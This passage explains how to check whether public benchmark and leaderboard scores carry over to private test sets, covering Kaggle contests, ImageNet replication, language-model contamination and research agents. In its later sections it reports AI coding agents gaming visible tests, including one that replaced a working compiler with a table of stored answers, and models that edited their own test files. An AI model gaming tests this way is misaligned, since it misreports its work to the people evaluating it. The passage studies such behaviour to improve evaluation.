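In two other popular competitions, the top submissions' public and private scores differed by about a point. Private scores were higher on a speech recognition task and lower, as expected from overfitting, on a task about insurance purchases. The insurance test had nearly 200,000 items and accuracies were around 55%, so the standard deviation under the null model is only 0.24 points. The one-point drop is about four times that, so it is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

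The null model treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but all the submissions share one, so a single unlucky split can make thousands of gaps look suspicious. Roelofs and colleagues therefore pay more attention to the size of the gaps than to the p-values. In some competitions the p-values matched the null model anyway, which they consider strong evidence that nobody had overfitted.

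The competitions with large mean gaps had tiny or non-random test sets. Nearly all were class exercises, whose organisers may have taken less care than those running contests with prize money. A similar statistical test wasn't possible for the 86 competitions with other metrics, because Kaggle's archive lacks their results for individual items. The authors could only inspect the plots and look for explanations of the odd ones, so the evidence there is weaker. They did not study regression competitions.

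### Why the order still matters

Someone choosing a system from a leaderboard needs the ranking to hold on new questions. If it doesn't, the public ranking was a poor guide, whether the cause was overfitting or noise.

How much the mistake matters depends on how far apart the systems are in accuracy. In the example with 1,000 entrants, the public leader would be about 0.2 points less accurate on average than the best entrant. That gap could decide who wins a prize, but few users would notice it.

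An analyst can allow for this by ignoring pairs of systems that are nearly tied. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does so when it tests a method for predicting a model's benchmark scores without running every benchmark. Among pairs of models whose true scores differed by at least two points, the predictions put the better model first 88.0% of the time. With a gap of at least five points, this rose to 92.1%. An analyst could likewise calculate how often public and private scores put such pairs in the same order. If pairs that are far apart in public often swap places in private, noise is a less convincing explanation.

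Rank changes can also be a useful warning. Kaggle users call them "shake-up" and have published analyses of them. Roelofs and colleagues compared those analyses with their own, and the same competitions generally stood out as problems in both.

### What reordered some real leaderboards

Two competitions in *Kaggle Chronicles* show that large shake-ups can have very different causes. In one, the M5 contest on Walmart sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. This improved their public scores, and sales had risen in June in each of the previous five years, but June 2016 did not follow this pattern. Some of the public top 100 fell a long way, and teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

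It is debatable whether to call this overfitting. The teams tuned to public feedback, but the multiplier would probably have improved forecasts for other products in the same weeks too, because it captured a real trend that then ended. In Recht and colleagues' breakdown of the gap, most of the loss would come from the change in the kind of question (B − A), not from fitting the particular public questions (A − P).

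The other competition asked entrants to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. With only about 310 samples available, the scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions. The ranking reflected hardly any real differences between submissions, so a reshuffled leaderboard would be weak evidence of overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* also reports that private scores typically differ from public ones by 5–10% of the range of public scores. This figure ignores the direction of each difference, so both luck and overfitting increase it.

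Poor marking can change how systems rank even when the questions stay the same. Yu and colleagues re-marked 11,041 software patches with stricter tests, which rejected 2,184 of them. The top five agents lost an average of 14.56 points, and the leader dropped to fifth and the third-placed agent to eighth. An agent tuned to the original tests might well produce patches that pass only weak tests, but an untuned agent might too, so the change in rank doesn't distinguish between them.

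### When scores fall but the order holds

A high ρ does not prove that public scores are sound either. The best-known example comes from Recht and colleagues, who tested existing models on new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had been competing on these benchmarks for almost ten years, always using the same test images. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build the new sets, which had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The old test sets serve as the public sets here, and the new ones as the private sets.

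Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point, so it cannot explain the ImageNet drops. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Change | Old rank | New rank | Fall on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | −2.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
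| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | −6.2 | 16 | 14 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | −8.1 | 27 | 27 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | −12.5 | 31 | 31 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | −10.7 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | −11.3 | 21 | 21 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | −12.5 | 64 | 64 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | −11.0 | 65 | 65 | 0.32 |

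Recht and colleagues argue that tuning to the old test images is an unlikely explanation. Later models came after more years of tuning. If their progress had been partly overfitting, each point gained on the old test should have brought less than a point on the new one. Instead, it brought about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

A slope above 1 does not necessarily mean that newer models are more robust. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

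Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Applying its inverse, Φ⁻¹, puts accuracies on what statisticians call the probit scale. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier falls by the same distance on this scale.

The last column of the table applies this to the published accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the best and the weakest model both fell by 0.45. A uniform increase in difficulty would explain the steep slope, and the results show no sign that the newest models had overfitted more than the oldest. On ImageNet, the newer models fell slightly further than the two oldest. Either a little extra tuning or a wider range of difficulty in the new set could have caused that.

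If overfitting inflates every old score by the same number of points, neither the order nor the slope will show it. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such overfitting would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

Kaggle's random splits provide that kind of test. Most of the mean gaps there were close to zero, so a large uniform inflation cannot have been common. Kaggle competitions do not last for a decade, though, so this result may not apply to benchmarks that have been used that long.

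### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. For ImageNet, they had asked online workers to pick out the images that matched a label. The share of workers who picked an image, its selection frequency, is a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. The researchers then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

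| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original ImageNet images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same website, but average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Δ can evidently depend heavily on details of how the private set is built.

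The first set supposedly matched the original images in selection frequency, so it should not have been harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall to noise in the matching, which caused regression to the mean, here among images rather than systems. Each selection frequency came from only about ten workers. The candidate pool contained many poor images, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was often a mediocre image that happened to get generous workers. The original images had already passed a quality filter, so the same measured frequency was more likely to be accurate for them.

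In a simplified version of the model, the new set is a mixture of images like the originals and images like those in the unfiltered pool. The share of images like the originals is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, that share is about 71%.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected judgements from 40 new workers per image. In the original measurements, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, 73% against 71%. In the new judgements, they had a lower one, 80.7% against 85.2%. After adjusting for this gap and for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average fall were still unexplained.

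Those 3.6 points might be due to overfitting or to some other difference between the images. Unless the new images were easier in some way that nobody measured, overfitting is unlikely to have raised all the scores by the same large amount. Attributing the whole fall to overfitting would overstate its effect at least threefold.

Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why so many years of tuning caused so little overfitting. Researchers may in effect follow the Ladder, a method that posts a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Standard training methods may also produce too narrow a range of models to fit the test set's quirks. Their experiments offer little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

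*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends using ImageNet scores to judge which model is better, and being cautious about using them to predict error rates. This advice seems right for the image classifiers in these studies, but it is harder to justify for language models.

### Language models and uneven contamination

The ImageNet classifiers were all trained on the same training set. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, cites evidence that rankings are stable only when models share a training set. Language model developers each gather their own data, so test questions can end up in one model's training data but not another's.

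Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. Human solvers found the new problems no harder, completing an average of 4.36 in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 of the originals. Two language models served as untuned references because they were released before GSM8K, and they also did about equally well on both sets.

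Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The affected models had not simply memorised answers, since Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A rank correlation could easily miss a pattern like this. Suppose the models' public scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their drops from public to private score vary independently of the public scores, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then 20/√(20² + 3²) ≈ 0.99. Among leading models whose public scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same drops would lower it to 0.80. Comparing a wide range of models raises ρ but makes it harder to detect contamination that would change the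 order among close competitors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether leaked questions explained the losses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has seen in training. The rank correlation between this measure and the loss was 0.36 (p = 0.03), so leaks probably explain part of the pattern. But Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the test text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models assigned it a high probability but had small losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score, either of which could inflate a public score even if no questions leaked.

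*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a more extreme example. When leaked questions earned no credit, ERNIE fell from first to last of four models. The original and adjusted averages have a rank correlation of −0.8, and the mean across the models fell by 6.1 points. The order changed because the leakage was so uneven. Two models lost less than 2 points each, while ERNIE lost 16.6. The adjusted averages are not private scores, however.

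By contrast, the ranking did not change in another experiment in the same paper, which tested two AI models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only two models, ρ has to be either 1 or −1, so an unchanged order is weak evidence of anything. The falls might reflect overfitting to the familiar tasks, but without an untuned reference it is hard to know how much harder the changes made them.

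A high correlation may also be uninformative if the private material has leaked, because a model that has learned from both the public and private parts of a benchmark will score too high on both. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents get the instructions but not the tests that grade their work. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included apparent rules from the hidden tests that were not in the instructions or earlier tool outputs, compared with one task for its predecessor.

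### What the GIM correlation shows

*GIM* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between ability estimates from its 615 public problems and those from its 205 private ones. The researchers ran the models before releasing any of the 820 problems, so no model could have trained on them, whatever the correlation. The correlation is therefore a baseline for models without contamination. It shows that the two sets rank such models similarly, which makes the private set a suitable comparison for later models, but it doesn't show that the benchmark will resist leaks.

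One contaminated model would also barely change the correlation. The models' abilities span about 3 logits (units of log odds), which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. With that spread, inflating one model's public score by half a logit would lower the correlation only from 0.970 to about 0.965. Detecting such a model requires checking the gap between each model's public and private scores.

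The original comparison also could not have detected an advantage shared by every model. *GIM* estimates the difficulty of each problem from the same models' answers. If all the models had done unusually well on the public problems, it would have rated those problems as easier, and the public and private ability estimates would still have agreed. For new models, the researchers can use the difficulties they estimated before the release, which will reveal a shared advantage if later models all do better on the public problems than those difficulties predict.

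*GIM* plans to review any model whose two ability estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. This rule looks too strict. The paper gives 95% intervals of about ±0.05 logits for the full set of problems, so if the public and private problems are equally informative, the threshold would be roughly 0.12 logits. The median difference among the 47 clean configurations was 0.13, so at least half would have been flagged for review.

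A threshold based on the clean configurations would be safer. The 95th percentile of their gaps was 0.45 logits, so a larger gap would be unusual without contamination. But this threshold could miss smaller effects, and 0.45 logits is not trivial. By comparison, raising the setting for how long a model reasons before answering from lowest to highest added 0.6 to 0.9 logits for several model families.

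## Do public scores help choose among one developer's many attempts?

Most of the correlations discussed so far compare systems from different teams. A developer with 30 versions of one system has a harder time comparing them, because the versions are much more alike than rival teams' systems. Public scores can rank teams roughly correctly and still be little help to a developer choosing among its own versions.

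### Why versions are harder to rank than teams

Only the questions on which two systems disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on a share d of n questions, the luck that can change their order has a standard deviation of about √(d/(2n)) per system. This simplifies the noise model in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). The next table applies the simplified model to made-up but plausible numbers, with 100 questions in each set and true scores that carry over perfectly from public to private.

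| | Rival teams | One developer's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which two systems disagree | 20% | 10% |
| Luck that can change the order, points | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of true scores, points | 8 | 1 |
| Expected correlation between public and private scores | 0.86 | 0.17 |

This is range restriction again. Similar versions share much of their luck, but the true differences between them shrink even more.

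The developer has also usually kept each version because of its public score. If the developer changes one thing at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the public score, the scores of the kept versions rise at every step. Some of those rises are luck, and the developer has discarded the unlucky versions that would have revealed this.

Hu and Tang measured the effect with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites, and the rewrite with the best public score replaced the current instructions if it beat them. The researchers also scored rewrites on 600 held-out items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 public items, the best scorer's real lead over the average rewrite in its round was 1% to 51% of its apparent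 lead. In a later, pre-registered experiment, the public scores of the final instructions were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 public items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

A version that scores well by luck can also block better ones, because later versions have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Consistent with lock-in, changes that beat an already selected version overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points with 16 items, compared with the 9.7 points Hu and Tang would expect on a fresh set of questions. They did not isolate the cause.

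The correlation within one developer's record depends heavily on which versions it includes. The seven submissions that Patel lists from the reasoning-puzzle contest have a ρ of 0.27. The one with the best public score was another entrant's model, which he had run for comparison. Without it, ρ rises to 0.70. Also removing his weakest submission, which scored 76.8% on both sets, lowers ρ to 0.46. With so few submissions, none of these values is precise. Patel had not nominated the submission with his best private score, 86.0%, for the final ranking, so that score did not count.

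### Large and small changes in a muscle-ultrasound contest

In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) analyses his own submissions to the UMUD Challenge, a Kaggle contest, checking his public scores change by change. His entry finished 69th of 690 teams. Entrants had to measure the length of the fibre bundles, their angle, and the thickness of the muscle from ultrasound images. The public score covered 103 images and the private score 206. Both scores are errors, so lower is better.

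The score averages the errors in the three measurements, each divided by a tolerance, so the effects of changes to different measurements add up. Kooklan could therefore compare two submissions that differed in one respect and see how that change affected the public and private scores. As a check, he used the separate effects of four changes to predict the private score of a submission that combined them, and his prediction of 0.27993 was exactly right.

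He collected 65 such comparisons. Public and private effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.58. They had the same sign in 45 cases (69%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The results differed greatly between kinds of change.

| Changes | Comparisons | Pearson's r | ρ | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 45 (69%) |
| To his own measuring software | 24 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 17 (71%) |
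| To how he blended in other entrants' published predictions | 21 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 19 (90%) |
| Late corrections | 20 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 9 (45%) |
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 29 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 23 (79%) |
| Public effect from 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 10 (67%) |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 12 (57%) |

The overall r is probably higher than ρ because large changes influence r more. The estimate of r is also less certain than it would be with 65 independent comparisons, because many of the comparisons share a starting submission. When Kooklan resampled the 13 starting submissions, the 95% interval for r was 0.39 to 0.93.

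The late corrections were small, such as multiplying the lengths by 1.03 for images from two scanners. The ones in his final entry lowered the public error by 0.00921 and raised the private error by 0.00025. Kooklan calls this adaptive overfitting, but selection bias in the best score is enough to explain it, because he had picked the best of about 20 corrections. If none of them had any real effect, the expected private gain would be zero, which is close to the observed change.

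He also estimated how noisy the public effects were. If a change's effect varies across images with variance s², its public effect, measured on 103 images, has variance s²/103. The difference between its public and private effects has variance s²(1/103 + 1/206), which is 1.5 times as large. The standard error of a public effect is therefore √(2/3) times the typical difference between the two effects, or about 0.008 for the late corrections. Kooklan had chosen most of these corrections for public gains of 0.002 to 0.004. With a standard error of 0.008, the public score would get the sign of such an effect right only 60% to 70% of the time. He warns that this figure reflects both luck and real differences between the two sets of images.

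As a guard against overfitting, Kooklan built a simpler version with a single length correction for all scanners, though he still chose the size of that correction by public score. Its private error was higher than his final entry's (0.281 against 0.276). Even large changes in public error did not always carry over to the private images. He kept an old model because the angles from two newer ones raised the public error by 0.014 and 0.009, but on the private images those angles lowered the error by 0.012 and 0.005.

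The gap between public and private error is weaker evidence about tuning than these comparisons are. The final entry's error rose by 0.037, from 0.239 in public to 0.276 in private. The error of one of the published programs that Kooklan ran unchanged rose by nearly as much, 0.034, so most of the gap probably comes from harder private images or an unlucky split. This program is an imperfect reference, because its author may have tuned it to the same leaderboard. The error of an early version of Kooklan's software hardly rose.

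### Research agents and noisy validation scores

An AI research agent can make far more attempts than a person. It writes a program to train a model, checks the model's score on a validation set, and uses that score to decide what to try next. Here, the validation score is the public score, and the score on a separate test set is the private score.

Researchers often test these agents on old Kaggle contests and report a medal rate, the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that choosing each run's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a research agent from Meta. This gain is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the attempt with the highest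 test score was usually also lucky on the test set.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that much of the problem came from how agents measured their own progress. In earlier systems, an agent would often split the data itself, score its own model and report the result. A favourable split or a bug could make a poor attempt look good, and no later attempt could replace one with a falsely perfect score.

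For AIRA2, they took the scoring away from the agent:

- They split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission, and used the same split for every attempt.
- They hid the labels of both 10% sets. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agent saw only its score on the search set.
- Neither the agent nor the search program used the last 10% until the search was over.

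They then ran AIRA2 with and without this procedure on 30 Kaggle contests. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is 100 for first place among the human entrants and 0 for last.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. The paper's text gives smaller gains, taken from a plot, of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. By either set of figures, the procedure helped a lot, and without it two more days of search brought no improvement.

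Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the overfitting that earlier researchers had reported. Their main evidence is a comparison between choosing the final submission by its search score and choosing it by its score on an untouched set. If the agent had been overfitting the search set, choosing by search score should have given worse and worse test results as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched set was only marginally better. They add that real overfitting may still appear when agents get more computing time.

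This is good evidence that a fixed, hidden search set stayed useful for 72 hours. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong before, because the ablation removes the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate final set all at once, and any of these could account for the difference. Noise and overfitting also partly overlap as explanations. An agent that tries many random splits and keeps the luckiest result has a public score that is too high, even if it has memorised nothing.

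### How little feedback an agent needs

A yes-or-no answer can be nearly as useful to an agent as an exact score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight machine learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. One experiment used a stricter form of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, in which the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. On all eight tasks, its models did as well on held-out data as those of an agent that saw exact scores, or slightly better.

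In another experiment the agent saw exact scores, but the researchers limited what it could pass on. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words). A third agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the original code. It came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the three failures were all in image classification. Agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the first agent's earliest models, so the third agent's results depended on the summaries.

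These results help explain why repeated feedback often does so little harm. To overfit a validation set, a model has to contain information about that set, and a sequence of yes-or-no replies or a 32-token note can carry only a limited amount.

The mathematical version extends the guarantee for k classifiers fixed in advance. Suppose that validation feedback can lead the agent to at most M different models, and that someone could in principle list them all before seeing the validation data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every model on the list is within

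√[ln(2M/δ)/(2n)]

of its true error, where n is the number of validation items. The agent may adapt as much as it likes, because whichever model it ends up with was already on the list.

One-bit feedback makes it possible to count the models on the list. If the training data and the agent's random choices are held fixed, each sequence of replies leads to exactly one model. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements, counting the first submission as one. The seventh improved model depends only on which six of the other 49 submissions were improvements, so there are about 14 million possibilities. With 5,000 validation items and 95% confidence for all seven checkpoints together, the formula gives a margin of 4.7 points for that model and 2.4 points for the first submission, which depends on no feedback. The first margin is only about twice the second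 because M, the number of possible models, appears inside a logarithm.

With exact scores, an accuracy on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values, so 50 replies could in theory lead to 5,001⁵⁰ different histories, and the margin grows to about 21 points. This is a worst case. When real agents saw exact scores, their validation and held-out results stayed much closer than that on all eight tasks.

The formula is much less useful for the 32-token summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, it gives a margin of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since it counts every possible string of tokens, most of which are nonsense. The bound also applies to the model built from the summary, not to the original. The case for the summaries therefore rests on the experiment. Both arguments also require that the language model did not see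 the validation data in its own training, because limiting feedback cannot remove information gained that way.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation questions and answers and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. They cut the CIFAR-10 validation set, for example, from 5,000 images to 200. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. The agents had mostly trained their models directly on the validation data.

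That figure shows what agents can do when they have the answers, but it does not estimate how often they overfit when they see only scores. It still supports the argument about information, because agents working from 128-token summaries could not reproduce the inflated results. They fell more than 5% short of the original validation result at all 38 of those checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

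The size of the validation set also matters when choosing between attempts. In the ordinary experiments, every classification task had at least 5,000 validation items, and the agents were often choosing between clearly different strategies. Kooklan's late corrections had much smaller effects, and he judged them on 103 images.

### When every attempt passes the public tests

Agents can also push public scores so high that the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes ten runs in which two coding agents were repeatedly pressed to improve a public score. Both agents took shortcuts, one usually in the first or second round and the other after several ordinary attempts. Every run reached a public score of 100%, while average private accuracy stayed near 81%.

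*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger programming tasks. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in a single query.

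Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had almost the same visible score with each of three search methods, and its hidden score was 43 to 48 points lower.

Rank correlation doesn't help here. If every public score is 100%, ρ is undefined, and if the scores differ slightly, tiny differences determine the order. A SpecBench task has 59 visible tests on average, so a single test is worth about 1.7 points and could decide an agent's rank. A ρ near zero would show that the visible tests no longer separated the agents, but not whether their programs worked. The ceiling on public scores in the AssetOpsBench contest had a similar effect. Patel and colleagues note that one entry scored 18 points lower than several others in public but would have ranked above them on the private set.

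Even when ρ is uninformative, the mean gap Δ is still useful. If all the public scores are near 100%, Δ is close to the average private score minus 100, so it shows how much to discount a perfect public result. But gaps do not help compare two agents with equal public scores, because the difference between their gaps equals the difference between their private scores.

Selecting by visible score can favour the worse of two attempts by the same agent. In one SpecBench run, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. An early attempt was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt was a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers and printed them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because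 it had the higher visible score.

### Is the whole gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden scores the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. They argue that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that met it would pass both sets. They therefore take any gap to show that the agent has gamed the visible tests.

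The table of stored answers clearly fits that description, but the argument does not work for every gap. A program can fail the hidden tests because it is incomplete, even if its author never tried to exploit the visible ones. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on the hidden tests. In Recht and colleagues' breakdown, part of the gap may come from a harder kind of question.

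Several of the SpecBench results fit this explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if the hidden tests were simply harder. Gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs have more features that can interfere with each other, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason for the trend.

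Zhao and colleagues also tested what happened when agents could see tests that combined features. The gap should have closed if the agents could already pass such tests and had only lacked a reason to. It fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but it grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others. They conclude that some combinations are difficult to get right. If so, reward hacking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

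The strongest evidence comes from a compiler that nobody had tuned to SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using different tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures were on tests of whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, something its developers' tests had never covered. It passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined features.

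This looks more like an oversight than reward hacking of the other test collection, as Zhao and colleagues see it, since the compiler works and nobody had checked how it handles invalid code. Either way, the visible SpecBench tests cannot have caused the gap. The autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so subtracting 14.5 leaves about 40. That remainder could still include a good deal of ordinary difficulty, because this compiler was a strong program and its developers had used the collection that supplied half of the hidden tests.

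Reward hacking can be defined more strictly when answers can be checked exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that tested their answers, which the models could edit. It counted a solution as reward hacking only if the test passed and a separate check showed that the answer was wrong. The original test checked the answer completely, so a wrong answer could pass only if the model had altered the test or the puzzle. SpecBench's visible tests cover only part of what a program must do, so a faulty program can pass them without tampering.

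Someone has to read the SpecBench programs to separate the two. Zhao and colleagues did so and found few deliberate exploits. Most of the faulty programs had features that worked alone but not together, or failed in unusual cases.

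## How should the check be run and reported?

Researchers often publish too little data for others to run the check. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC Prize's puzzles, found that only 13 of 66 papers reported both public and private scores. Systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on 100 or more. The survey attributes the difference to chance, favourable choices of tasks, and overfitting that tests with few tasks did not detect.

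### Before comparing the scores

The analyst should fix the list of systems and the rule for choosing each one's submission before anyone sees the private scores, because different choices can give very different results for the same contest. Keeping only the public leaders makes Δ more negative through regression to the mean, and adding a few very weak entries raises ρ. Using each entrant's final submission is reasonable. If the analyst instead uses the submission with the best public score, they should also record how many attempts each entrant made, because selection bias grows with that number.

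Next, the analyst should score several untuned reference systems on both sets, because organisers can misjudge difficulty. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the organisers meant their evaluation sets to be equally hard, but found evidence that the public set was easier than the private one. They listed small samples, contamination, overfitting and uncalibrated difficulty as possible causes, but did not know which was responsible. Testing untuned systems with no exposure to the tasks would have narrowed the list, because only sample size and difficulty could have caused a gap between their public and private scores.

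*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test for language models. It scores a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on a similar new one, then fits a smooth curve that predicts the original score from the new one. A suspect model's excess is its actual score on the original benchmark minus the predicted score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, so the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 percentage points. The test estimates uncertainty by resampling both the reference models and the questions.

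The method used 20 reference models and a hypothetical one that guesses at random. There was no guarantee that the 20 were free of contamination, but contaminated references make the test more cautious because they raise the score it predicts for other models. In a trial on models deliberately trained on test questions or rewordings of them, the method detected 98% of the cases in which the gains did not carry over to new questions.

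### Plotting and reporting

A plot of private score against public score, with the reference systems marked, can show patterns that ρ and Δ hide, such as one system falling much further than the rest, most systems having the maximum public score, or a curved relation between the two scores.

The report should then give ρ and Δ together, with:

- a confidence interval for ρ and the number of systems, because ρ is imprecise when few systems take part;
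- the number of different scores in each set, because ties limit ρ;
- the number of questions in each set, because short tests weaken the correlation;
- the change in the reference systems' scores, because Δ is hard to interpret without it.

Showing which leaderboard ranks are uncertain also helps. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues did this by drawing 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks and ranking all 173 models again on each sample. The two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and 13 models had plausible rank ranges that overlapped at the top. If those 13 changed places on a private set, that would be weak evidence of overfitting.

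### Estimating the highest attainable correlation

An observed ρ needs a comparison value, because noise keeps it below 1 even if nobody has overfitted. An analyst can get one from the private questions alone:

1. Estimate the private set's reliability, R, from random halves with the Spearman–Brown formula, as described earlier.
2. If the public set has k times as many questions, estimate its reliability as kR/(1 + (k − 1)R).
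3. Multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root. By the attenuation formula, this is the expected ρ if the systems' true public and private scores agree perfectly.

For example, if a private set of 100 questions has a reliability of 0.70, a public set of 50 similar questions should have a reliability of about 0.54. The highest expected ρ is then √(0.70 × 0.54) ≈ 0.61. This is an average, so a particular result can exceed it by chance.

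Splitting the public questions directly would be less safe. If some entrants have tuned to the whole public set, their advantage appears in both halves and looks like a reliable difference in ability, even though it won't carry over to the private questions.

What the analyst splits also matters. *The Illusion of Robustness* split repeated trials on the same questions to test whether each model's reactions to irrelevant text were repeatable. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on HLE, a harder benchmark. Splitting trials accounts for randomness in a model's answers but not for chance in which questions the organisers drew, so it would set the maximum too high for a public-private comparison.

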